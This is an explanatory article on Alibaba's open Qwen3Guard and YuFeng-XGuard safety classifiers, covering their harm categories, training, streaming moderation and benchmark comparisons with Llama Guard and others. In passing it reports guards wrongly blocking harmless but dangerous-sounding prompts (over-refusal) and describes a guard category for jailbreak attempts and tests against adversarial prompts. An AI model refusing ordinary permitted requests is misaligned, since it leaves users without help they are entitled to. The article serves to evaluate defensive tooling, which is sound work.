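# Qwen3Guard and Alibaba's other safety and moderation models

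## What has Alibaba released, and what does Qwen3Guard count as harmful?

Qwen3Guard is a family of AI models that check text for harmful content. The Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, released it in September 2025, and anyone can download and run the models. They label what a person asks an AI system, or what the system answers, as Safe, Unsafe, or, for cases in between, Controversial.

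Developers call such a tool a guard model, or a guardrail. The usual comparison is Meta's Llama Guard, released in 2023. On the day Qwen3Guard came out, the software developer Simon Willison noted that it looked similar in purpose to Llama Guard. Alibaba Cloud also sells AI Guardrails, a checking service that uses Qwen3Guard technology.

### What a guard model does

A guard model is separate from the model that answers the user. *PGuard* (2026), a paper on moderating AI output, contrasts this "external" arrangement with "native" guardrails, which take their safety signal from inside the answering model. Running a second model takes additional computing power, but it lets the operator replace the chatbot and keep the guard.

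The operator also has to choose where to use Qwen3Guard. *FreoStream* (2026), a paper on guards for live text, tests it in three positions. A guard that checks only the prompt can stop a conversation before the chatbot writes anything, but it has to predict what the response would have been. A guard that checks the prompt and the finished response can use the whole exchange, but a service that displays text as the chatbot writes it will already have shown the user any harmful part. In the third position, the guard checks the response token by token as the chatbot writes it (a token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read and write).

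In all three positions, the guard only supplies a label. In the workflow Qwen describes for developers, the surrounding software controls whether the conversation continues.

Prompt classification judges what the user asked, and response classification judges what the AI system answered. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) sets a different standard for each. A prompt is a problem if it raises a potentially harmful topic or tries to draw out an unsafe answer, while a response is a problem if it delivers harmful information or advice. A harmful prompt can therefore have a safe response, and a guard should be able to label the pair that way.

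Precision and recall are two of the three numbers researchers use to score guard models. If a test set contains 100 harmful items, a guard might flag 80 of them along with 10 harmless ones. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which here is 80 out of 90, or 0.89. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flagged, which is 80 out of 100, or 0.80. A guard with low precision gets in the way of ordinary users, while one with low recall lets harmful text through.

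F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Here it is 0.84, or 84 on the 0-to-100 scale that most papers use. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a guard cannot get a high score by flagging everything. The score also depends on who labelled the test set, because they decided what counted as harmful.

### Releases from September 2025 to December 2026

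Qwen (2025) announced Qwen3Guard on 23 September 2025 as the first safety guardrail model in the Qwen family. It has two versions. Qwen3Guard-Gen writes a verdict on a complete text, and Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token of a response as the chatbot generates it. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3Guard*, an English copy of the launch post, recommends Gen for work away from live users, such as labelling and filtering datasets or supplying rewards when training another model, and Stream for live conversations.

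Each version comes in three sizes, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so there are six guard models in all. Larger models need more computing power, and Qwen's Chinese launch post markets the range for uses from small local devices to cloud services. All six have open weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, so companies can modify them and use them commercially. Qwen's model card for the smallest Gen model has shown more than 1.3 million downloads in a month.

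On 30 September the team also published Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, a chat model it had trained with feedback from Qwen3Guard-Gen. On 16 October it released Qwen3GuardTest, a public dataset for testing guards on streamed responses and on thinking content, the reasoning text that some models write before their final answer. In part of the dataset, human annotators marked the first harmful sentence in each response. The technical report appeared as a preprint in October, although the launch post had already linked to a copy.

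Qwen seems not to have released a newer guard model than Qwen3Guard. In late July 2026, Qwen3Guard was the only guard series in Qwen's full list of model collections on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, even though the list already included the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 language models. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported the new flagship in mid-November, and by early December open Qwen4 models had begun to appear on Qwen's *Collections* page. No Qwen4 guard has appeared with them. *PGuard*, a November paper with experiments on Qwen3.5 models, still cites Qwen3Guard as the Qwen guard.

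Alibaba also has another open guard model, YuFeng-XGuard (2026), which is separate from the Qwen series. Like Qwen3Guard, it reads only text. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for systems that generate audio and video, tested both guards on tasks that included pictures or video clips, but they could read only the accompanying text.

### The harm categories

The Qwen team's safety policy lists eight categories of harm that Qwen3Guard should catch. A ninth category, Jailbreak, applies only to prompts.

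| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Violent | Instructions or advice for committing violence, including making or obtaining weapons; also depictions of violence |
| Non-violent Illegal Acts | Guidance on crimes such as hacking, theft or unauthorised drug production |
| Sexual Content or Sexual Acts | Any sexual imagery, reference or description involving people, including illegal or unethical acts |
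| Personally Identifiable Information | Unauthorised disclosure of details such as ID numbers, addresses, medical records or passwords |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | Encouragement of, or methods for, suicide, self-harm or activities that could cause serious injury |
| Unethical Acts | Discrimination, hate speech, insults, harassment, threats, defamation, extremism and other conduct that is unethical even where it is legal |
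| Politically Sensitive Topics | Deliberate falsehoods about government actions, historical events or public figures |
| Copyright Violation | Unauthorised copying or adaptation of protected works such as novels, scripts and lyrics |
| Jailbreak (prompts only) | Explicit attempts to override the AI system's standing instructions or its training |

The Jailbreak category applies only to prompts because it describes a method of attack. If the attack works, Qwen3Guard classifies the response by the harm it contains. For example, if a jailbreak produces bomb-making instructions, the response falls under the Violent category.

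Some of the categories are very broad. Violent covers depictions as well as instructions, so read literally it includes a lot of crime fiction. Sexual Content covers any sexual reference, lawful or not. Unethical Acts ranges from rude remarks to extremist propaganda, so an operator learns little from the label alone about how serious the text is. There is no category for false medical advice, or specifically for sexual material involving children. The definition of Sexual Content gives rape, bestiality, incest and sexual slavery as examples but doesn't mention children.

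Of Qwen3Guard's categories, Politically Sensitive Topics has the name that least matches its definition. The definition covers only deliberately false information that is "demonstrably untrue and poses risk of public deception or social harm", though the name suggests that the whole subject is off limits. Read literally, the definition excludes accurate criticism of a government and honest mistakes.

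The models may not keep to that definition, because the instructions that Qwen3Guard-Gen receives with each text name the categories without defining them. In practice, the boundary depends on the examples the team used in training. The team tests the political category on an in-house Chinese dataset, in which it counts 862 of 1,412 prompts as harmful, but these published totals don't show which political statements the team treats as false.

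### Severity labels and the two modes

Qwen3Guard gives every text a category and one of three severity labels: Unsafe, Safe, or Controversial. Unsafe content is generally considered harmful in most settings, and Safe content is generally considered harmless. Text is Controversial if its harmfulness depends on the context or the application.

Qwen3Guard-Gen's instructions define the middle label, Controversial, differently for prompts and responses. A prompt is Controversial if it contains nothing explicitly prohibited but someone could misread, misuse or exploit it to get unsafe content. A response is Controversial if it is not explicitly harmful but could become risky or offensive with a different audience.

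In the model card's example, Qwen3Guard-Gen responds to the prompt "How can I make a bomb?" with two lines, "Safety: Unsafe" and "Categories: Violent". When the developer adds a reply in which the AI system politely declines, the model classifies the reply instead, as Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard* also describes. The output is then "Safety: Safe" and "Categories: None", with a third line, "Refusal: Yes", that appears only in response classification. Operators can use this line to count how often a chatbot refuses requests, which matters because a chatbot that refused everything would look very safe.

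Many operators need a yes-or-no decision, so they must choose how to treat the middle label, Controversial. Strict mode counts it as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. The guard's output is the same in both modes because the operator applies the mode afterwards. A service for children could therefore use strict mode and a tool for crime novelists loose mode, both with the same model.

Qwen3Guard has a middle label because people who build safety datasets disagree about where harm begins. Zhao and colleagues found more disagreement over prompts than over responses, and they suspect the cause is a difference in philosophy. Some datasets label a borderline question safe on the assumption that the AI system will answer it sensibly, while others label it unsafe so that it gets blocked. A guard with only two labels has to follow one of these policies, but a third label lets the operator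 choose. On Aegis, a public dataset with a strict policy, the 8B Gen model scores an F1 of 91.4 on prompts in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. Loose mode does better on the more permissive OpenAI Moderation dataset.

However, the Controversial label has no finer grades, so an operator can only treat all the text under it as safe or all of it as unsafe. The label is also based on disagreement between models that the team trained for the purpose, not on a survey of what people find controversial.

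### The claim of 119 languages

Alibaba says that Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, and in its launch post it promises "consistent, high quality safety performance" across them. The list includes some small languages, such as Friulian, Ligurian and Tok Pisin. The total is generous, since Arabic accounts for eight entries and Chinese for three (simplified, traditional and Cantonese).

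The training data is far more concentrated. Of the roughly 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses used to train Qwen3Guard-Gen, 26.6% are in Chinese, 21.9% in English and 9.9% in Korean. Indonesian, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Thai make up between 2.5% and 5.4% each. These 13 languages account for 22 of the 119 entries on the list, and the other 97 entries share the remaining 5.6%, or about 67,000 examples.

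Much of the data outside the main languages is probably translated. Safety datasets in other languages are scarce, so the team used its own translation model, Qwen-MT, to translate existing material into 15 more languages, then checked the results with automatic tests and manual spot checks. Translated data covers the harms the original writers had in mind, but it is less likely to include the slurs, euphemisms and local scams that a native speaker would think of. The team does not say which 15 languages it used. If they include the 11 named ones other than Chinese and English, only four of the 15 come from the rest of the list.

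For most of the 119 languages, then, the claim rests on transfer. The Qwen3 models that the guard is built on had already learned many languages before safety training began, and the team expects what the guard learned about harm in Chinese or English to carry over. This expectation is reasonable, and some evidence for it comes from two test sets, one with prompts in 40 languages and one with responses in 17. At best, these cover a third of the languages for prompts and a seventh for responses.

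In those tests the transfer works better for responses than for prompts. On responses, the 8B Gen model in strict mode scores 78.4 in English and averages 77.0 over the eight languages grouped as "others". On prompts, its score falls from 92.1 in English to an average of 83.9 over 30 less prominent languages. The smallest Gen model's score falls further, from 90.2 to 72.2. The team reports only an average for those 30 languages, so readers cannot look up how well the guard works in any one of them. The team also warns that the Stream version may make more mistakes in languages with little training data.

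Outside researchers have begun to rely on Qwen3Guard's broad language coverage. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models that reports results by dialect, uses Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. Arabic makes up 4.7% of Qwen3Guard's training data, and the Qwen team's own tests don't separate Arabic dialects.

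## How do the guard models reach a verdict?

Qwen3Guard-Gen is a Qwen3 chat model that the Qwen team trained further, specifically to label text. It writes its labels the way a chatbot writes an answer. The team used supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's parameters until it reproduces the correct labels for many example texts. What the guard flags therefore depends largely on its 1.19 million training samples and on who labelled them.

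### Training data and labels

People labeled some of the samples, and language models generated others. To get prompts, the team broke its safety policy into finer topics, collected a few examples for each, and had language models write more. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team used keywords to vary the wording. For example, prompts about explosives had to include terms such as "bomb", "TNT" or "black powder". The team also paired harmful prompts with similarly worded harmless ones, such as "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake". A guard that had learned to react to the word "make" would misjudge the second prompt.

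Harmful responses were harder to find, because chat models with safety training rarely write them. The team therefore used base models such as Qwen2.5-72B-Base, which are trained to continue text but not to behave as assistants. It also collected thinking content from the reasoning models QwQ, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1. This material is long and informal, and a guard trained only on finished answers would have had few similar examples in its training data.

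Several Qwen models then labelled the unlabelled samples, and the team combined their answers by vote, taking the most common answer for the harm category and the refusal label. On a set that people had also labelled, the combined severity labels reached an F1 above 90. That is good agreement, but a dataset of this size could still contain a fair number of errors. The voting models also come from one family, so the vote won't correct mistakes they share. In a later test on hand-labelled samples, the 4B Gen model assigned most categories well and did worst on copyright, which is rare in the data.

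### Where the Controversial label comes from

Few samples had the Controversial label at this stage, so the team produced more by making models disagree. It had noticed that the mix of training samples changes how tolerant a guard becomes. A model trained on two Safe samples for every Unsafe one was more permissive than a model trained on equal numbers, and it moved some borderline texts from Unsafe to Safe. The team used this effect as follows:

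1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on half A with different mixes of Safe and Unsafe samples, so that one is stricter and the other looser.
3. Have both models label half B. If they agree, the sample gets the label they agree on. If they disagree, it becomes Controversial.
4. Swap the halves, so that models trained on B label A.

The split matters because a model tends to repeat the labels it has already seen in training, which would hide the borderline cases.

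The technical report contradicts itself on step 2. It first says that extra Safe samples make a model more permissive, then says that the strict model is the one trained with extra Safe samples. The first version is more plausible, since a model trained mostly on Safe labels will tend to predict Safe. The method works either way as long as one model ends up stricter than the other, but anyone reproducing it would have to check which version is correct.

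To measure the effect of the label, the team trained the 4B Gen model with and without it. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Test set | Without the label | With it, strict mode | With it, loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat (prompts) | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation (prompts) | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |
| Aegis (prompts) | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| Aegis 2.0 (prompts) | 86.6 | 86.0 | 81.3 |
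| Think (responses with thinking content) | 77.1 | 82.5 | 78.3 |

Compared with a guard that has no middle label, Qwen3Guard in the right mode scores about ten points higher on the two permissive test sets, ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation, and about five points higher on Aegis. In the wrong mode it scores lower, by five points in strict mode on ToxicChat and eleven in loose mode on Aegis. A researcher can pick the better mode after seeing the scores, but an operator would first have to label a sample of its own traffic to find out which mode suits it. The experiment also leaves out a simpler alternative, a guard with two labels and an adjustable threshold, although the technical report mentions that Google's ShieldGemma takes that approach.

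A final round of label clean-up brought smaller gains. The team split the data again and used models trained on one half to correct the labels of the other, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the teacher. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The clean-up raised the 4B model's average on prompts by 0.5 points in strict mode and 1.1 in loose mode, with similar gains on responses. Nearly all of the strict-mode gain on prompts came from ToxicChat.

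### How Qwen3Guard-Stream scores each token

Qwen3Guard-Stream also starts from Qwen3, but it doesn't write its verdict. The team attached two classification heads to the model's last layer, one for prompts and one for responses. A head is a small set of weights that converts the model's internal state into probabilities for each label. After the model reads a token, that state is a list of numbers, *h*, and each head computes:

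x = LayerNorm(W₁h)

severity = Softmax(W₂x)

category = Softmax(W₃x)

The three W's are tables of weights learned in training, and each head has its own set. LayerNorm puts the numbers on a common scale, and Softmax turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The technical report's formula for the response category uses the prompt head's weights. This must be a misprint, because prompts have one more category than responses, Jailbreak, so the two heads can't share those weights.

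Qwen3Guard-Stream processes the whole prompt and classifies it once, at the last token. It then scores each token of the response as the chatbot produces it. The software stores the state of the conversation between tokens, so the guard only has to process what is new. According to the model card for the 8B version, the guard takes token IDs from Qwen3's vocabulary as input, which makes it easiest to use with a Qwen3 chatbot. If the chatbot uses a different tokenizer, the operator has to convert its output into Qwen3's tokens as it arrives.

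To train the response head, the team needed to know the first unsafe token in each harmful response. The team's existing labels covered only whole responses, so it located these tokens automatically.

Several language models continued each prefix of the response (the first token, then the first two, and so on), and Qwen3Guard-Gen judged the completed texts. A prefix became a candidate if at least 85% of its continuations were judged Unsafe or Controversial, a threshold that had agreed well with human labels in a pilot.

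This test alone would often place the start of the harmful content too early. If a response to a request for bomb-making instructions opens with "Here are the steps", most continuations might be harmful, although nothing harmful has appeared yet. The team therefore had a second model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, judge the prefix by itself, with instructions not to guess what came next. The first token that failed both tests was labeled as the start.

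Every token before the boundary counts as Safe, and every token from there on gets the label of the whole response, even if the response ends with harmless advice. So the head learns whether a response has become harmful by a given point, not whether a particular word is harmful. It also learns from Qwen3Guard-Gen's judgments, including the wrong ones.

A guard that scores every token has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm in one response. To reduce false alarms, the Qwen team flags a response only when two consecutive tokens are labeled Unsafe or Controversial. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a paper on a rival streaming guard, uses the same rule in its own tests of responses.

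### How early the guard catches harmful text

The Qwen team tested when the guard first flags harmful text, using the 813 responses in Qwen3GuardTest in which annotators had marked the first harmful sentence. The annotators marked sentences because people seldom agree on the exact token. The guard's first flag fell in the marked sentence in about 86% of the responses. For 569 samples that also contain thinking content, the team instead measured how often the guard caught the unsafe text within 128 tokens, or very roughly a hundred English words. It did so in 66.8% of them.

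Every response in the 813-response set is harmful, so the 86% figure doesn't measure false alarms on safe text. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) reran the smallest Stream model on the same responses, with its threshold set to flag at most 5% of a separate collection of safe responses. It detected 84.7% of the harmful responses, and its first flag fell in the marked sentence in 77.1%. With the limit at 1%, those figures dropped to 61.0% and 43.3%, and the typical delay rose from 7 tokens to 17. An operator who can't tolerate many wrongly interrupted conversations should expect results closer to those at the 1% limit.

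*NExT-Guard* (2026), which presents another competing guard, tested the 8B Stream model on 300 responses with human labels for each token. Many of the model's interventions came near the beginning, before any unsafe content had appeared, which the paper attributes to the model reacting to keywords. Qwen's result may differ partly because its test counts a flag at the start of the right sentence as a hit, even if the harmful words come later in that sentence. The samples also differ, as *NExT-Guard* chose responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate.

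### What streaming costs

Qwen3Guard-Stream is less accurate than Qwen3Guard-Gen because it has to judge a response before seeing the end. Zhao and colleagues put the average loss at about two points of F1. On English responses, the 4B model's score falls from 83.7 with Gen to 81.8 with Stream. The smallest model loses much more on multilingual prompts, where its average drops from 74.8 to 64.4. The largest Stream model, at 8B, brings little benefit in English, where it scores slightly below the 4B model on both prompts and responses.

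In return, Stream needs far less computation than repeated checks with Gen. The team simulated a service that sends the response so far to Qwen3Guard-Gen after every 32 new tokens. For a 320-token response, Gen would process 32 tokens, then 64, then 96 and so on, for a total of 1,760, while Stream would process 320. In the team's measurements, Stream's processing time grew almost in proportion to the length of the response, while Gen's grew much faster.

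Streaming moderation still slows a chatbot compared with having no guard. Zibakhsh and colleagues ran the smallest Stream model beside a chatbot of the same size, for one user on one graphics card, and the time per token rose by 84–89%. With about 2,000 tokens of context, output fell from 336 tokens a second to 181. A small guard should add proportionally less time to a much larger chatbot. Zibakhsh and colleagues' own design runs the safety check inside the chatbot and shares most of its weights. It added 3.5% to the time per token and caught nearly as many harmful responses as Stream, though they had used Qwen3Guard-Stream to locate the unsafe text in its training data.

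### YuFeng-XGuard: a verdict first, an explanation afterwards

Alibaba's AAIG group built its guard model, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, to explain its verdicts and accept new rules from the operator. The model card, *YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B* (2025), gives a publication date of 29 December 2025 and an Apache 2.0 licence. Lin, Liu, Huang and colleagues published the paper, *YuFeng-XGuard*, in January 2026. The model comes in two sizes, 8B and 0.6B, both with the Qwen3 architecture.

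XGuard sorts harms into 28 categories under nine headings: crime, hate speech, physical and mental health, ethics, data privacy, cybersecurity, extremism, inappropriate advice, and risks involving minors. It has categories for unqualified medical advice and child abuse, which Qwen3Guard lacks, but none for copyright or political falsehoods.

The categories come from S-Eval, a safety benchmark that several of the same researchers helped create. S-Eval also supplied a large part of the training data, along with other public datasets. One language model wrote a label and an explanation for each sample, and a stronger one checked them. When a new label contradicted a dataset's original one, the team removed some of the samples, whereas the Qwen team used disagreement to create a third label. The final 2.8 million samples include the same texts under several different instructions, so the count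 is hard to compare with Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million.

The first token XGuard writes is a category code, such as "dw" for dangerous weapons or "sec" for safe. The probability of this token serves as a confidence score. The operator sets a threshold for each category, and the text counts as unsafe only if the score for the chosen category reaches it. A live service can stop the model after the first token. For an audit or an appeal, the model goes on to write an explanation.

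Applied literally, this rule can pass a text that XGuard rates as probably harmful. If XGuard gives a text a 40% probability of being about weapons, 40% of being about terrorism and 20% of being safe, no category reaches a threshold of 50%, so the text passes. The example code in Alibaba-AAIG's *YuFeng XGuard Reason 8B* returns scores for several categories at once, so an operator could avoid this by adding up the scores for all the harmful ones.

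The model writes its explanation after the verdict, so the explanation can't have influenced the verdict and is better understood as a justification of it. Lin and colleagues also tried the reverse order on a smaller training set, and accuracy mostly fell. For example, F1 on responses dropped from 80.6 to 78.3. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, removed most of this penalty. The team left reinforcement learning out of the released model because it did little for the quick verdict.

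Operators can change the 8B model's policy without retraining it by adding a plain-language rule to its instructions. The rule can add a category, or widen or narrow an existing one. In one of the paper's examples, a shopping site adds a category for prohibited goods that includes hunting tools. XGuard then flags a request for marketing copy for a mousetrap that also catches weasels. To train XGuard to follow the rule instead of giving its usual verdict, the team had another model write rules that either kept or reversed the original verdict on a text.

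It follows new categories better than changes to existing ones. On the team's own shopping test, the 8B model scored an F1 of 91 when rules added new categories. When rules widened or narrowed existing categories, its F1 was 75 and its precision was 65%, so about a third of the texts it flagged were acceptable under the new rule. Qwen3Guard's operators can only choose between strict and loose modes, which also means they can't introduce errors by writing a bad rule.

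Lin and colleagues report higher average F1 scores than Qwen3Guard-Gen on general safety tests. The averages include S-Eval, on which XGuard has an obvious advantage, and leaving it out changes the result:

| Average F1 | XGuard 8B | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, all ten test sets | 82.8 | 77.7 | 78.1 |
| Prompts, without S-Eval | 81.7 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
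| Responses, all seven test sets | 85.7 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| Responses, without S-Eval | 84.9 | 84.4 | 85.9 |

Qwen3Guard in loose mode moves ahead on responses, but XGuard keeps a three-point lead on prompts. Most of that lead comes from an over-refusal test, where XGuard scores 41.9 and Qwen3Guard 21.5. Both scores are low, so both guards still struggle with harmless questions that sound dangerous. The 0.6B XGuard scores within a point of the 8B version on both full averages, so it is the more interesting model for an operator with little computing power, though it can't take new rules.

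## How does Qwen3Guard compare with Llama Guard and other guard models?

Qwen3Guard finds more harmful text than Llama Guard in tests by the Qwen team, by academic researchers and by Mistral, which has a competing guard. Its lead over the strongest other guards is smaller, and it sometimes scores below them on prompts. Llama Guard 4's one clear advantage over Qwen3Guard is that it can read images.

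### How the designs differ

Most comparisons use the version of Llama Guard 3 with 8 billion parameters, which processes text. Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion and processes both text and images. According to *SalamahBench*, Meta made it by cutting down a larger model and training the result on data from Llama Guard 3, with additional images and languages. Researchers were still testing Llama Guard 4 as Meta's guard in July and September 2026, so it was probably the newest version then.

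Llama Guard labels a text safe or unsafe and names a category, but has no equivalent of Qwen3Guard's Controversial label. Its categories follow a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that publishes AI benchmarks. Unlike Qwen3Guard, the list has separate entries for child sexual exploitation and for unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Qwen3Guard covers ordinary insults, whereas the MLCommons entry on hate speech is limited to protected characteristics. Qwen3Guard also covers false claims about governments or history. These differences affect scores because a guard loses points whenever a test set counts as harmful something the guard's policy allows.

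Neither Qwen3Guard nor Llama Guard is designed for operators to rewrite its policy, according to *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on Mistral's guard. Meta releases Llama Guard under its own community licence, which has more conditions than Qwen3Guard's Apache 2.0 licence.

### The Qwen team's results

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives these average F1 scores:

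| Test sets | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B | Llama Guard 3 8B | Llama Guard 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 79.4 | 75.9 |
| English responses | 83.9 | 70.7 | 67.5 |
| Chinese prompts | 85.1 | 45.6 | 44.1 |
| Chinese responses | 87.1 | 62.2 | 56.5 |
| Multilingual prompts | 85.0 | 46.6 | 41.7 |
| Multilingual responses | 77.6 | 65.8 | 53.4 |

Llama Guard 4 scores below Llama Guard 3 in every row, so an operator that only moderates text has little reason to prefer the newer model. The gap between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard 3 varies a lot between English test sets. Qwen3Guard in strict mode and Llama Guard 3 both score 99 or more on HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests, two sets of plainly harmful prompts. On SafeRLHF responses, Qwen3Guard in strict mode scores 70.5 and Llama Guard 3 scores 45.2.

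The largest multilingual gap, 38 points on RTP-LX prompts, has little to do with language. Llama Guard 3 scores only 50.0 on the English prompts, and its average over all 40 languages is barely lower. *SalamahBench* describes most RTP-LX prompts as sentence fragments that contain toxic language, not requests for help with something harmful. Qwen3Guard's policy covers such language much more fully than Llama Guard's, so the gap probably reflects a difference in policy more than in ability.

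The response test is a better measure of language ability. Llama Guard 4's score drops from 66.4 in English to an average of 53.4 over all 17 languages, while Llama Guard 3's drops by about four points and Qwen3Guard's by about one.

### The choice of mode

Qwen3Guard's averages use whichever mode, strict or loose, scored better on each test set. The team says so in notes to its tables, but the other guards had no such choice. Fixing one mode throughout gives these averages for the 8B Gen model:

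| Test sets | Better mode each time | Strict only | Loose only | Best guard from another developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English prompts | 90.0 | 86.2 | 86.3 | 87.0 (PolyGuard) |
| English responses | 83.9 | 83.6 | 82.4 | 79.9 (WildGuard) |
| Multilingual prompts | 85.0 | 85.0 | 48.8 | 80.9 (PolyGuard) |
| Multilingual responses | 77.6 | 77.2 | 77.5 | 74.0 (PolyGuard) |

PolyGuard covers 17 languages, and the version compared here is itself a retrained Qwen2.5 model. WildGuard comes from the Allen Institute for AI in the US. Qwen3Guard loses first place on English prompts to PolyGuard when it is limited to one mode, but it stays well ahead of Llama Guard. It keeps its lead on responses in either mode.

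Loose mode lowers scores most on multilingual prompts, where the average falls to about the level of Llama Guard 3. On RTP-LX, the English score drops from 92.1 in strict mode to 74.8 in loose mode, and the Arabic score drops from 88.4 to 43.5. The prompts are similar across languages, so Qwen3Guard seems to label abusive text Unsafe in English but only Controversial in Arabic. An operator that chose loose mode after testing it in English could end up with a much weaker filter in other languages.

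The Qwen team argues in its defence that public test sets apply conflicting policies, so no single setting suits them all. WildGuard, for example, fits Aegis well but flags too much on OpenAI Moderation.

This is a fair point about the test sets, and it applies to operators that know which policy they want. But the comparison is still uneven, because only Qwen3Guard's mode was chosen separately for each test set. Choosing ShieldGemma's threshold the same way might have raised its averages too. The fixed-mode figures are a better basis for choosing a guard.

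### Political content in the Chinese results

The average for Chinese prompts covers only three test sets, and one of them is PolST, the Qwen team's private collection of politically sensitive text. On PolST prompts, Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 in strict mode, compared with 48.3 for PolyGuard and 19.8 for Llama Guard 3. The Qwen team wrote the policy, trained the guard on it and built the test, so a large lead is unsurprising. Llama Guard's low score is at least partly because the ML Commons hazards it uses don't include false claims about governments or history.

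Without PolST, Qwen3Guard averages 78.0 on Chinese prompts in strict mode and 81.8 in loose mode, compared with 78.5 for PolyGuard and 58.5 for Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard therefore beats PolyGuard only in loose mode, and its lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks from about 40 points to about 20. On Chinese responses without PolST, Qwen3Guard scores 84.3 in strict mode and 85.2 in loose mode, still ahead of WildGuard at 76.1.

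The political category is defined to cover only deliberate falsehoods, but we can't tell from the PolST scores whether the guard also flags true statements. An F1 of 88.6 on prompts could mean very few false alarms, or as many as 220 among the 550 harmless prompts (40%). For responses, the strict-mode score of 90.4 allows false alarms on up to about 21% of the harmless ones. Precision and recall would narrow this down, but the team doesn't publish them for PolST.

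For *SalamahBench*, researchers used Qwen3Guard to sort the prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, and then checked the categories by hand. The prompts that Qwen3Guard had labelled Politically Sensitive Topics consistently fit the ML Commons category for defamation, which covers false and damaging claims about living people. This is a small piece of outside evidence for the narrow definition, but because AdvBench consists of harmful requests, it can't show how the guard treats an accurate account of, say, a protest.

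A proper test would give the guard true and false statements about the same events, in Chinese and in other languages, and count how many of each it flagged. Measurements of censorship in Qwen's chat models don't show what the guard flags, because they record what a different model refuses to discuss. Operators would be unwise to block text automatically on the political label alone until they have run such a test on their own material.

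### Independent tests

*SalamahBench* compares the guards on Arabic responses with human labels. Its researchers, who work at the company Compumacy and at universities in Saudi Arabia, the US and the UK, don't present a guard of their own. They collected 1,440 responses from three Arabic chat models. Two people labelled each response, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 610 of the responses unsafe. The published accuracy and recall figures imply these counts:

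| | Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | Llama Guard 4 | PolyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84.7% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Unsafe responses flagged, out of 610 | 543 | 143 | 41 |
| Safe responses flagged, out of 830 | 153 | 32 | 21 |

PolyGuard's accuracy was barely higher than the 57.6% a guard would get by labeling everything safe. A difference in policy can't easily explain Llama Guard's poor result, because the human labels followed the same ML Commons list that its categories come from. Qwen3Guard was the only one of the three that caught most of the unsafe responses, but it also raised nearly five times as many false alarms as Llama Guard.

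Qwen3Guard's recall of 89% is probably too high an estimate for a live service, though, because of how the researchers chose the responses. They aimed for a sample in which at least one guard had flagged about half of the responses, and Qwen3Guard had flagged nearly all of that half. Harmful responses that every guard missed are therefore rarer in the sample than they would be in ordinary traffic. Still, the gap between Qwen3Guard and Llama Guard is too wide for the sampling alone to explain.

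The detailed results are less even. Among responses about child sexual exploitation, Qwen3Guard flagged about 31 of the 87 safe ones, and its accuracy was 70.8%, slightly lower than if it had labeled every response safe. Across all responses, its label for whether the chat model had refused was correct only 72.6% of the time. The test also provides little evidence about Arabic dialects, because the chat models wrote 98.5% of their responses in standard written Arabic even though the prompts came in six varieties of the language.

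Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on English prompts. Young works at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and the study doesn't offer a competing guard. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B had the highest accuracy, at 85.3%, followed by WildGuard at 82.8%. Llama Guard 3 8B scored 48.4%. It let through nearly all the harmless prompts but caught 21.8% of the harmful ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 82.0%.

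Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on prompts from public collections to 33.8% on 145 prompts that were new to the study, the largest drop of any guard tested. The new prompts were harder because their wording generally didn't make a harmful purpose obvious. Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have learned the patterns of public test sets, or been trained on some of the prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove this.

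Accuracy on the two groups isn't directly comparable because they contain different proportions of harmless prompts. About 38% of the public prompts are harmless, against 7% of the new ones, so a guard that lets most prompts through scores lower on the new set even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy falls from 51.1% to 24.8%, but the published figures imply that it caught roughly a fifth to a quarter of the harmful prompts in both groups. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, catching about 90% of those in the public set but only about a third of those in the new one.

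On the new prompts, Qwen3Guard was still nine points more accurate than Llama Guard 3 8B, but each figure has a margin of error of about eight points. Some guards did better than Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard 3 1B had the highest accuracy, at 51.0%, but it also wrongly blocked 36% of harmless prompts in the study as a whole. Blocking harmless prompts has little effect on accuracy in the new set because almost all of its prompts are harmful.

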